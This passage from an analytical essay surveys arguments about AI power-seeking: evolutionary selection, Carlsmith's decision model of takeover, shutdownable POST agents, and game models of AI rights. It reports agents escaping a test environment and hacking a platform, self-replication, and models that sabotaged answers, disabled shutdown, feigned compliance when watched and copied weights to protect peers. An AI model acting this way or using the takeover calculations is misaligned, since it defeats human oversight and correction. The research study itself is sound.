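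The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels revived the dispute in 2026. Their paper, summarised in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They fear that the first could turn into the second. They object to the comparison with animals partly because farmers never bred cattle to be cleverer than farmers, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability and so may close the gap in ability that lets people stay in control.

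In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that decades of selection made chess computers far better than any grandmaster without making them harder to control. This shows that skill at one game doesn't bring a wish to escape. It is weaker evidence about agents that write software and use the internet, because their skills include those needed to escape.

Müller and his co-authors also observe that many people now do the selecting. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public, so even if its makers selected for docility, later users may select for virality or the ability to evade filters. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, only with many breeders, as with medieval crops and dogs. He is right that the selection isn't blind, but people can deliberately breed evasive systems, and the rest of us would have to deal with those systems whether or not blind selection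 had produced them.

The most advanced case in dispute is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite themselves and a program archives the results. Müller and colleagues think it is moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that an agent's chance of producing offspring depends largely on its scores on two sets of programming problems that people chose. Developers also decide which large models to train, release and withdraw. In terms of who controls reproduction, AI development today is clearly closer to breeding than to natural selection.

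Breeders don't necessarily get what they want. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, stress that people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this is probably true, but says farmers also worked for millennia without understanding genetics. Farmers, though, weren't breeding animals that might recognise a test. Boudry and Friederich consider a system that hides its selfishness from its selectors, but object that it must already be selfish to have a motive for hiding, so this scenario can't explain where selfishness came from. That is a fair point about motives, but in the market for schedulers, undetected borrowing spreads without any such motive because the laboratories reward its results.

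Boudry goes further in the later essay, arguing that a gene's future frequency can depend on whether it deceives successfully, whereas nothing about a deployed language model's propagation depends on whether it deceives anyone. This is too strong, because if a model cheats on a test and its developers keep it for its high score, its deception has helped it to propagate. *Evolving Deception* (2026) studied a related process, in which six language-model agents revised their own strategies while competing in 50 scenarios. The agents drifted towards deception and increasingly explained their dishonesty away. They did not reproduce, so the process was closer to learning than to natural selection, but competition still favoured deception without anyone needing to want it.

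One of Boudry's readers thought that OpenAI agents had blurred the line between domesticated and feral AI when they broke out of a test environment in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If anything, the incident is a problem for Boudry's claim that self-preservation and dominance must come from either direct programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. He can keep the claim by limiting it to drives that a system has for their own sake, but it then no longer covers an agent that breaks into a computer as a means to an end.

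A transition to blind selection would require AI systems that copy themselves outside human control and pass variations on to their copies. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting and made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They agree that evolution did not produce these abilities but think they make uncontrolled evolution possible. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to assess whether the whole system around a model could evolve, as well as what the model can do.

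Boudry would also ban the release of self-replicating agents, but he thinks someone will probably release one eventually, by accident or on purpose. He expects the result to resemble the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He acknowledges that humans drove several large animals to extinction, but replies that those animals were much less intelligent than us, whereas feral AI would have to compete with well-behaved AI. This reply assumes that developers have succeeded in breeding well-behaved AI, and Müller and his co-authors doubt that behavioural tests can confirm that they have.

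## The view that motives, options and the odds of success decide

In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith treats power-seeking as the result of a decision that depends on what the agent could do as well as on what it wants. An AI system whose good behaviour nobody can confirm may still have no reason to seize power. It might expect the attempt to fail, or already be getting most of what it wants.

The essay lists three groups of prerequisites for going rogue in the way the classic arguments describe. The first concerns agency. The system must be able to search through plans and choose among them, its behaviour must come from that search, and it must keep to a plan long enough to carry it out. It must also consider a rogue plan at all. Most employees never think of embezzling, and would reject the idea if they did. A sociopath, by contrast, might never think of robbing an elderly neighbour simply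 because he hasn't noticed how easy it would be. Carlsmith is more worried about relying on this kind of failure to notice, because people would be safe only while a superintelligent system kept making a mistake.

The second group concerns motives. The system must care about some result in the world and look far enough ahead to gain power and then use it. The third concerns incentives. The best rogue plan must look better overall to the system than the best plan that stays within bounds.

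Agency belongs mostly to the mind, although the software around a language model affects whether its plans lead to action. Motives belong to the mind too, but whoever assigns the task influences how far ahead the agent looks. Incentives depend on both the mind and the situation. For instance, moving the scheduler's password file would have removed its option of logging in but left its skill and goals unchanged.

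### When an attempt is worth making

Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million. If she succeeded, she would have to live abroad under a false identity. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she would value the money in that new life, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught.

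A simple calculation puts these together. Let success be worth 1 to an agent and failure 0, and let peaceful cooperation be worth c, which lies somewhere in between. The attempt also has a cost, d, because the agent is averse to what it would have to do, and it bears this cost whether or not it succeeds. If the agent puts its chance of success at p, an attempt is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − d = p − d,

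so the agent tries only if p is greater than c + d.

| Value of cooperation (c) | Agent tries if d = 0 | Agent tries if d = 0.05 | Aversion that would stop it even if success were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | above 60% | above 65% | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | above 90% | above 95% | 0.1 |

If her chance of success is 50%, the employee stays honest in all of these cases, even when she has no scruples. A weak scruple (d = 0.05) adds only 5 percentage points to the chance of success she would demand, whereas raising c from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 30.

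People can also change how bad failure is, though fixing its value at 0 hides this. Suppose that, on another scale, the theft is worth 100 to her, her job 60 and getting caught 0, so c is 0.6. If a harsher penalty lowers the value of getting caught to −100, her job is 160 points better than getting caught and the theft is 200 points better, so c rises to 0.8. Threats could in principle deter an AI agent in the same way, but Carlsmith is very wary of using punishment as a safety tool, for ethical and practical reasons.

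An agent's goals mainly affect c. If the scheduler only wants this week's simulations finished, controlling the whole laboratory would gain it little, and c is close to 1. If it wants to run as many simulations as possible forever, or has come to want power for its own sake, c is lower. Training shapes those goals and sets d, by making the agent more or less averse to lying, stealing or hacking. Deployment mainly affects p, through passwords, monitoring and other systems that might raise an alarm, but it also affects c and d. People can raise c by offering the agent something better, perhaps including legal ways to earn and own things, and they can raise d by closing every route to power except those that require it to lie.

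Carlsmith calls shaping what an agent wants "motivation control" and shaping what it can do "option control". He thinks writers on AI safety pay too much attention to the extremes: an AI that people could trust with any amount of power, and security that would hold even if the AI had the worst possible motives. Societies prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong, and neither has to work perfectly.

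### What happens as systems become more capable

More capable systems will generally have a better chance of success. Suppose c is 0.9 and d is 0.05. The agent cooperates when its chance of success is 50 or 90 per cent, but makes the attempt at 96 per cent, even though its motives haven't changed. A long record of cooperation by weaker systems is therefore limited evidence about how a stronger one will behave, even if the stronger system wants the same things.

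Greater capability can also reduce d, since an agent with more routes to power is more likely to find one that its scruples allow. In the limiting case, which is the one the classic argument covers, success is practically certain and some route violates none of the agent's scruples. The agent then tries to take power whenever c is less than 1, that is, whenever it would be even slightly better off in control.

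Bostrom calls a lead big enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent agent would have one if AI capabilities rose extremely fast, but doesn't think this is obvious. Slightly weaker AI systems would already exist, some guarding the project that built the new one, and rival developers would have powerful systems too. Several AI systems might join forces, but they would have to share what they won. If half of the world is worth 0.5 to an agent whose c is 0.6, it has no reason to join even a plot that is certain to succeed.

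This is only partly reassuring, because the guards are also AI systems that could go rogue. Carlsmith expects that, by default, humanity will keep control only because AI systems choose not to take it or because active efforts to restrict them succeed. This dependence seems to him much harder to avoid than a single system with a decisive lead.

The calculation uses the agent's own estimate of p, which may be wrong. An overconfident agent could try when its real chance is tiny, and people would learn something about its motives while they could still respond. An agent with accurate beliefs would wait. The calculation also assumes that the agent weighs its options, so it is little help in explaining a language model that misbehaves because it is acting out a character.

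### Goals that make power less attractive

Some researchers want to give AI systems goals that would keep them safe even if their other motives turned out badly. One way is to limit goals in time, as Boudry proposed for the coffee robot. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar proposal by D. A. Dalrymple, in which the agent prefers to shut down after a certain period. Such an agent has no reason to pursue a ten-year plan to take over the world, but it may still break rules when the benefit comes quickly, as the scheduler did.

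Another idea is to make each additional unit of resources worth less to the agent than the one before. *Risk-Averse AIs*, a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that such an agent could prefer a modest but certain payment to a gamble on taking everything. Suppose a takeover has a 50% chance of giving the agent everything and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. If the agent values resources in proportion to their quantity, people would have to offer it more than half of everything. If it values them in proportion to the square root of their quantity, anything over a quarter is enough, because √0.25 = 0.5. With the tenth root, less than a thousandth is enough. Forethought thinks the payments could be as small as about 10 cents a day, though it gives practical and moral reasons for paying more.

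If the chance of success rises to 99 per cent, the agent that uses the tenth root needs more than 90 per cent of everything to cooperate. Forethought accepts that small payments would not work for AI systems that are almost certain to succeed, and intends the method for earlier systems. A reader objected that paying these systems to behave would prevent the failed rebellions that might warn people, leaving only attempts that nobody could stop. The reply was that people could pay an AI for compelling evidence that it, or another system, was misaligned. That would be a better warning than a rebellion, as long as the AI valued the payment more than keeping the secret.

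Training this caution is also difficult. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, point out that developers can feasibly train it only on low-stakes gambles. A model could learn to turn down a risky bet for a thousand dollars and still take one for control of the world.

### Goals that make shutdown irrelevant

Other proposals focus on one kind of power, the ability to stay in operation. Stuart Armstrong suggested adding a correction to an agent's utility function so that the agent always values shutting down exactly as much as carrying on. If carrying on would bring the scheduler 20 more finished jobs, the correction credits it with 20 jobs when it shuts down, so it gains nothing by interfering.

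Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, objects that such an agent behaves as if it were certain that nobody would shut it down. It has no incentive to keep its off switch working. It would also start a month-long calculation the evening before the laboratory was due to close, because the chance of interruption wouldn't affect its choice.

Thornley's alternative is an agent that satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is roughly one possible life of the agent. The agent can prefer one life to another of the same length for almost any reason, but it has no preference between lives of different lengths. For Thornley, this means that it chooses between them at random.

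A POST agent's lack of preference between a long life and a short one is different from valuing them equally. Thornley compares it to choosing ice cream. You might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, although you would always take the mint with chips over the plain mint. No assignment of utility numbers can describe these choices, because pistachio would have to equal both kinds of mint while one kind was worth more than the other. An agent that valued the two lives equally would start to prefer the long one as soon as it improved slightly, whereas a POST agent would still have no preference however much it improved.

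Suppose the scheduler can finish 10 jobs today and, if it is still running tomorrow, another 20. If it cooperates, there is a 90 per cent chance that the laboratory shuts it down tonight. By spending one job's worth of computing on resistance, it can reduce this to 10 per cent. The expected totals are

cooperate: 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 12 jobs
resist: 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 27 jobs.

An ordinary maximiser resists, but a POST agent compares the two options separately for each length of life. Cooperating lets it finish 10 jobs rather than 9 if it stops tonight, and 30 rather than 29 if it stops tomorrow, so it cooperates. Resistance nearly always uses some resources, and Thornley proves that, given a few further conditions, such an agent never gives up resources to change how long it runs. It might still block a shutdown by accident, for instance by building a factory on top of the only off switch, so people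 would need several switches.

Omohundro argues, using the example of a traveller who keeps paying for pointless journeys, that a capable agent should want to remove gaps in its preferences before somebody exploits them. Thornley replies that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider sticking to such a plan irrational, but an engineer only needs it to be possible.

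A POST agent can still make long-term investments. Thornley suggests imagining how you would live if you were certain that nothing you did could affect your chance of dying at any moment. You would probably still save money, but you might also be reckless, and Thornley shows that the agent would be reckless too. In his example, an agent working to increase its user's bank balance can earn $1 legally or steal $2. If it steals, it has a 99 per cent chance of being shut down before it can make another $100. If it works honestly, the chance is only 1 per cent. Honest work therefore brings in $100 on average, and theft brings in $3. The POST agent still steals, because theft brings in more both if it is shut down early ($2 rather than $1) and if it is not ($102 rather than $101).

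Thornley answers that the agent would let people shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing, so they could correct one mistake after another. That is an advantage, provided that the theft isn't itself a disaster. But the protection is narrow, because the agent still has reasons to acquire money, machines and passwords even though it has lost its reason to resist shutdown. The prospect of shutdown also no longer makes failure worse for the agent, so people have one less means of deterring it.

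### Whether such agents can be trained, and at what cost

The training method that Cullen and colleagues tested makes an agent repeat what looks like the same task 32 times. The agent gets less reward for choosing a length of life it has already chosen often. Because it can't remember its earlier choices, the best it can do is choose the length at random. They fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written descriptions of a game in which pressing a button gave it more time and let it reach a more valuable coin. In 1,000 new games, a model trained only to collect coins pressed the button every time. The model trained with the new method pressed it 436 times, and it always took the most valuable coin it could reach in the time it had.

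They then gave both models 100 scenarios that offered the option of influencing a human overseer to avoid shutdown. The ordinary model did so 91 per cent of the time and the specially trained one 47 per cent. This is a large improvement, but an agent of the kind Thornley describes should never have influenced the overseer, because leaving the overseer alone gave a better result for any given shutdown time. A rate so close to half suggests that the model may have learned mainly to pick at random. The test also used multiple-choice questions and a very small model, rather than attempts to stop an agent doing real work.

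Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the method sacrifices too much performance. The trained agent would decline to press the button about half the time, even if pressing it let the agent collect a million coins instead of one. Cullen and colleagues report high "usefulness" for their agents, but their measure leaves out this loss because it compares an agent's result with the best possible result for whatever length of life the agent chose.

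The loss would be larger in the game than in ordinary work. Almost any action there leaves some chance of both an early and a late shutdown, and Thornley argues that the agent would then compare actions in the usual way instead of choosing at random. It would still undervalue anything whose only benefit was to keep it running, such as asking permission to continue for another day when the work is going well.

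Thorstad also doubts that developers need to accept this drawback. His dog would like to eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. An AI that cared about people's wishes might similarly prefer to keep running until someone asked it to stop, then take the request as a sign that continuing could do harm. This is plausible for an AI that already cares what people want, but POST is meant for one that doesn't. Thornley thinks an aversion to resisting shutdown is harder to train than POST, because what counts as resistance depends on complicated human preferences. For example, an agent is resisting if it avoids shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by doing good work. How long an agent runs is easy to observe and reward.

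If highly capable agents can be trained to satisfy POST, then a capable planner could have thoroughly bad goals and still not resist shutdown. This would refute the claim that all capable planners resist it, but nobody has shown it for an advanced system. It would not refute the broader claim about power-seeking, since the same agent might still pursue power in other ways, such as by robbing a bank. Risk aversion discourages more kinds of power-seeking, but less so as success becomes more certain.

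Whether companies would adopt either method depends on its drawbacks for them. Forethought argues that risk aversion need not make a well-aligned AI less useful, which would remove one reason for a company to avoid it. POST might have greater drawbacks. In the experiment with the language model, it took significantly longer to reach full performance, and customers would not want an agent that stole for them and then got shut down. However, few customers want to pay for an agent that resists being shut down.

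### Whether customers will ask for dangerous agents anyway

Companies can build AI systems capable of seeking power even if they don't want them to seek it. People want AI that can spend a week on a coding project, design and carry out a new experiment, or run a company. Carlsmith argues that such work requires planning, persistence and concern for results, and that a system good enough at strategy to do it will also understand the advantages of power. He therefore expects that developers will, by default, build systems with the agency and most of the motives that power-seeking requires.

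He is less sure about long horizons. Many valuable tasks are short, and customers don't typically ask an AI to make them as much money as possible over all time. But some want a company to grow for five years or a pension fund to last for decades. Training might also produce a long horizon by accident, for example if a model learned a version of harmlessness that included preventing harm in the distant future.

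Commercial demand may supply the incentives as well. An agent that runs a company needs a bank account, access to the company's computers and employees who follow its instructions. These all raise its chance of success if it goes rogue. It also can't be averse to all power-seeking, because its job includes winning customers and acquiring resources. Its trainers have to make it averse only to the unintended kinds, which requires a much finer distinction than "don't acquire things".

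Customers, however, have no reason to want an agent that would rather control the world than do the work they give it, so the market doesn't require c to be low. Carlsmith thinks it is much less clear that the incentives will favour going rogue, even for superintelligent agents. He also thinks people could get a great deal of useful work from systems that lack some of the prerequisites. Looking for hidden weaknesses in code, or judging whether another system's proposed action is suspicious, doesn't seem to require planning far ahead.

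Competition seems most likely to do harm through the access companies give their agents. A company that lets its agent act without asking for approval gets all the benefit of the faster work, while others may bear much of the loss, as they did with the borrowed cluster. Companies will therefore probably grant more access than they would if they bore the whole risk themselves.

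## Whether AI systems and people would be opponents

An AI system can gain power without leaving people worse off. The case for expecting opposition is that idle clusters like the one the scheduler borrowed eventually run out, so a system that always has a use for more will at some point compete with people for what they are using. It may also have reason to stop people from switching it off or retraining it.

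Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model this reasoning as a game between people and AI systems. Their model covers systems of roughly human ability that can plan strategically and whose goals differ at least partly from ours. People can control much weaker systems anyway, and much stronger ones may have no reason to care what the law says.

### Why both sides attack

Under present law an AI system is property, and its owner can delete or retrain it at will, often with good reason. A system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. Salib and Goldstein count shutdown, retraining and total control as human "attacks", because each stops the AI from pursuing its goal, and they count anything that stops people from pursuing theirs as an AI attack. A side that attacked would try to disempower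 the other permanently, since a survivor might strike back. The only alternative to attacking is to ignore the other side. The table lists the AI's payoff first.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise, so it attacks in both cases. People face the same payoffs, so they attack too, and each side gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends only on the ranking of the payoffs, which follows from three assumptions: the winner takes what the loser would have used, fighting destroys some of the value, and attacking works better than defending.

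Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects deletion. A legal right not to be deleted might help a little. For example, such a right might leave an obedient AI with 1,500 while people get 3,500 from exploiting its work. The AI would then rather obey than fight and get 1,000, and people would rather exploit it than leave it alone and get 3,000. But if a successful one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division of it works, because giving the AI more than 1,000 would leave people with less than 3,000. People would also be tempted to withdraw a right that costs them money.

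Much of the opposition in the game comes from its choice of payoffs. A payoff of zero after shutdown makes sense for an agent with a goal that never ends, but not for a scheduling system whose work finishes on Friday, or for one of Thornley's agents, which has no preference between running for a long time and running for a short time. The game shows how conflict could follow if capable systems have lasting goals that clash with ours, but not whether they will have such goals.

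### How contracts change the payoffs

People and AI systems couldn't prevent conflict by signing a peace treaty, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein propose much smaller agreements, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Without enforceable contracts, even this trade is a prisoner's dilemma, since a buyer who already has the vaccine does better by not paying. If the AI could sue for payment, the buyer would lose that advantage. The AI would need two more rights, and corporations already have all three. It would need the right to own property, or its owner could confiscate the payment. It would also need the right to sue anyone who damaged it, or people could use threats to dictate the terms.

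In the example, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side, and a successful attack is worth 5,000. But an attack ends the game, while trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001.

| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0 / 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

Each side now does best to trade if the other trades, but it still does best to attack if the other attacks, so each has to trust the other to keep trading. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would also help build that trust, by showing what people intend.

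They leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than earlier ones, and say in a note that including it would generally just require more trades. But if the discount is large enough, no number of trades will match the 5,000 from attacking. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000. At 0.05 per cent the series is worth 6,000, which is again more than attacking. The discount could come from impatience, or from a small chance each time that people will cancel the AI's rights. So for peace to be the better choice, the trades have to be valuable enough and the AI has to be confident that they will continue.

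Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These results make it plausible that trade reduces conflict between groups of people, but the people on both sides had similar abilities and needed similar things to live.

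Property could also make an AI system more dangerous, since the system could spend its earnings on weapons or on making itself more capable. Salib and Goldstein would let it keep its rights only if it did not increase its ability to harm people. Owning property would also give it something to lose, so fines could deter it when they couldn't before. Salib and Goldstein would probably not give AI systems rights to privacy, to improve themselves or to make copies of themselves, because each could quickly change the balance of power on which the bargain depends.

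### When people have little to offer

Trade doesn't require people to be better than AI systems at anything. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays Betty $300 to do it, although Betty takes twice as long. Economists call this comparative advantage. An AI with the goal of finding prime numbers might similarly hire people to maintain its servers, even if its robots were better at the work, because running the robots would tie up chips it could use to find primes.

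Salib and Goldstein argue that trade with people could become more valuable as the AI became more capable, because its own time would be worth more. But dealing with people also takes some of that time. Suppose an hour on one of its chips is worth 10 to the AI, and repairing a server itself would take one hour of chip time. Hiring a person costs 3 in wages, plus a fifth of an hour of chip time, worth 2, to explain the job and check the result. The AI saves 5 by hiring:

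10 − (3 + 2) = 5.

Later, better robots let the AI do the repair in a tenth of an hour, at a cost of 1. If explaining the job to a person and checking the work still cost 2, the AI wouldn't hire anyone, even for free. That remains true if the AI's time becomes ten times more valuable, because the repair then costs 10 and the explaining and checking cost 20. Comparative advantage keeps people employed only if supervising them uses less of the AI's scarce resource than doing the work would.

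Even profitable work might not pay enough to live on. Salib and Goldstein accept that if electricity limits an AI, people become its rivals, because they need energy to survive. The AI would then have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein hope that a very capable AI would build fusion reactors. Chips would then be the scarce resource, and people, who don't need chips to survive, would be worth hiring again. That could happen, but people would first have to survive the electricity shortage.

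People who have nothing to sell may still be able to fight back. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. War is then worth 40 per cent to each, and both would prefer a peaceful settlement that gave them half. But if the AI has a 95 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 5 per cent, fighting is worth about 90 per cent of everything to it:

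0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90.

People could then get peace only by accepting less than a tenth. If the AI were certain to win without destroying anything, people would have no bargaining power. They could threaten to wreck their own power stations and factories. Salib and Goldstein mention an automatic system that would do this after a takeover, though such a system would be very dangerous.

Salib and Goldstein conclude that private-law rights would be more likely to reduce the risk than to increase it wherever they made a difference. That seems reasonable for systems that still need people. But if people expect to lose their usefulness, they have an incentive to strike while they are stronger, and the AI has an incentive to trade peacefully until it becomes the stronger side. Salib and Goldstein call the first problem a Thucydides trap, after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's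 fear of a rising Athens. They think trade avoids the trap because both sides gain, but it does so only if both expect the gains to last.

### What animals and states suggest

On a more optimistic view, creatures with different aims seem to benefit, avoid or ignore each other far more often than they try to wipe each other out. People look after bees because bees pollinate crops, keep away from jellyfish, and hardly think about plankton. A very capable AI would find it easier to destroy us, but also easier to work with us or stay out of our way, so on this view its ability gives no special reason to expect the worst.

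This is a good reply to the claim that different goals must lead to war, but it does less to show that people would be safe. Farmers and loggers have wiped out forest species they never noticed, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be similarly indifferent to people. We also can't infer much about the odds of peace from the number of peaceful relationships in nature, because most species don't occupy anything we want. People would be safer if an AI's projects used little land and energy, or used what we don't need.

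*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* describes how an AI might avoid confrontation with people by gradually building its own industry away from Earth, perhaps on Mars. For decades it would need complex parts from factories on Earth, and attacking people early would cut off that supply. By cooperating, it could slowly escape the risk of shutdown without having to defeat anyone.

The argument uses a model in which an agent compares a continuing risk of shutdown with what it would lose in a single confrontation that would end the risk. Suppose the agent gains 1 each month and discounts later gains by 1 per cent a month, so an uninterrupted future is worth 100 to it. If people have a 1 per cent chance of shutting it down each month, its future is worth only about 50, so it gains from any confrontation in which it would lose less than 50. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, its future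 is worth about 91, and a confrontation is worthwhile only if it would lose less than 9. The risk of conflict can also grow, because people who think the AI is about to fight have more reason to shut it down, which gives it more reason to fight.

An escape to Mars would remove one motive for conflict, but only if the AI expected people to let it leave. Once it no longer needed Earth, people would also lose much of their ability to influence it.

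States are perhaps a closer comparison than animals, since they plan and negotiate. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) disputes the claim that extremely powerful AI systems would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. States often have conflicting aims without destroying one another, and a state that wants power may still care a little about people in other countries. Replying to Svarc's criticism, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the general point but doubt that it applies to superintelligence. States deter each other partly because each can seriously damage the other, and people might not be able to do that to a vastly more powerful AI. Peace would also have to last for thousands of years, and in that time even states might cause an extinction-level catastrophe.

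Cappelen and colleagues add that opposition may depend on how people treat AI systems. If developers constantly destroy and replace the systems, take the products of their work and frustrate most of their goals, any desire the systems have for power or survival is more likely to end in catastrophe. On this view, the outcome depends partly on deployment, so people have some control over it. But good treatment doesn't help against a system that would do better without people however well they treated it.

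### Whether AI systems would side with one another

The two-player game treats all AI systems as a single player. Salib and Goldstein think this may be realistic for the first very capable system, because millions of copies with identical goals could act as one agent. Systems with different goals might compete with each other as well as with people, and some might take our side.

Cappelen and colleagues use a simple model to compare one superintelligence with many. It assumes, for illustration, that each has a 30 per cent chance of sharing human aims. If there is only one, people have a 30 per cent chance of surviving. If there are many and they bargain peacefully, those that share human aims might secure about 30 per cent of the resources, and people would survive. The result could be much worse if the systems fought, if the friendly ones were weaker, or if the others could easily kill everyone.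 It would also be worse if AI systems favoured one another simply because they were AI systems, and researchers have begun to look for signs of this.

In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2024) collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films, and had five language models write their own. The same models then chose between a human description and a machine-written one, seeing each pair in both orders. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, while human judges chose them only 36 per cent of the time. Laurito and colleagues warn that AI agents making economic decisions could discriminate against humans in general.

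The preference was large, but it was not necessarily loyalty. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of the choices to test whether each model favoured its own writing over that of the other models. The average advantage was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so the true advantage could easily be zero. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which come from the same company, showed no sign of favouring each other either. The experiment would almost certainly have detected an advantage of 5 points but could have missed one of 3 or less.

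A shared preference for a certain style would explain these results. Żatuchin cites Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models rate text higher when it is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. People who write their own advertisements could still lose business to people who use a chatbot, but the models wouldn't gain anything from this, and sellers could avoid the loss by copying the style.

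Experiments on shutdown come closer to testing loyalty. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports tests of eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, in which doing the assigned task would lead to another AI being shut down. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes one scenario, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server. In others, a model had to grade another model's work. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that the prompts never mentioned protecting the other model. The models learned about their past dealings with it from documents they read during the task.

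All eight models sometimes protected the other model. They put errors into their answers, changed settings to disable the shutdown, pretended to comply when they expected people to be watching, or copied the other model's weights to another server. They protected even models they recognised as uncooperative, but did so more often for cooperative ones, with rates of up to 99 per cent. They also resisted their own shutdown more when another model was present.

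This is strong evidence that language models will sometimes disobey people to protect another AI, but it doesn't show why. According to a second Fortune article (2026), the researchers suggested a general reluctance to harm other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity". Putting a person in the other model's place helps separate these explanations. A replication that did this with five of the models found no significant difference between protecting an AI from shutdown and protecting a human employee from being fired. The comparison is imperfect because losing a job isn't the same as being deleted, but the result favours a reluctance to harm others, which these models could have learned from human writing, over AI solidarity.

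Sympathy of this kind could still be dangerous. A laboratory that uses one model to check another needs honest reports, and inflated marks are no more useful when the checker gives them out of kindness than out of loyalty. AI systems can also work together against people's wishes without caring about one another, because they share a task, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

Robin Hanson, who compared AI systems to our own changed descendants, thinks people fear AI partly because they see it as an out-group and distrust it for seeming to belong to another side. This may well explain why people naturally talk about what "the AIs" will do to "us", as though all AI systems were on the same team. The experiments so far give little support to the idea that they are. But a fear with a tribal origin can still be correct, and the arguments about electricity and off switches would apply just as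 well to a single machine that felt no kinship with any other.

Hanson's explanation matters for another reason if capable systems do turn out to have lasting goals. In Salib and Goldstein's game with contracts, each side does best by attacking if it expects the other to attack. People who regarded every AI as an enemy would be more likely to shut systems down and break agreements with them, which could lead a system that would otherwise have traded with people to fight them.

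## What the mathematical results on power-seeking prove

Most of the arguments so far for the usefulness of power rely on examples, such as the chess robot and the robot that fetches coffee. An example can show that power is useful for one goal, but not that it is useful for most goals, let alone that most agents would seek it. Several researchers have therefore looked for proofs. An early theorem by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, which Tarsney summarises, concerns an agent that moves resources between separate regions of its environment. Fixed rules determine how each region changes and what new resources it yields. Tarsney thinks results that assume so much about the environment can give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of situations. Most of the later theorems build on a single, more general model.

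### States, rewards and what "most" means

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a Markov decision process, as Russell did for the coffee robot. The process has a finite list of states. A reward function, which represents the agent's goal, gives each state a number that the agent collects whenever it is in that state. The discount rate, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns as much discounted reward as possible.

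Turner and colleagues fix the environment and leave the rewards open. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the largest total discounted reward the agent can earn starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent gets it whatever it does next. The fraction at the front puts the result on the scale of a single reward.

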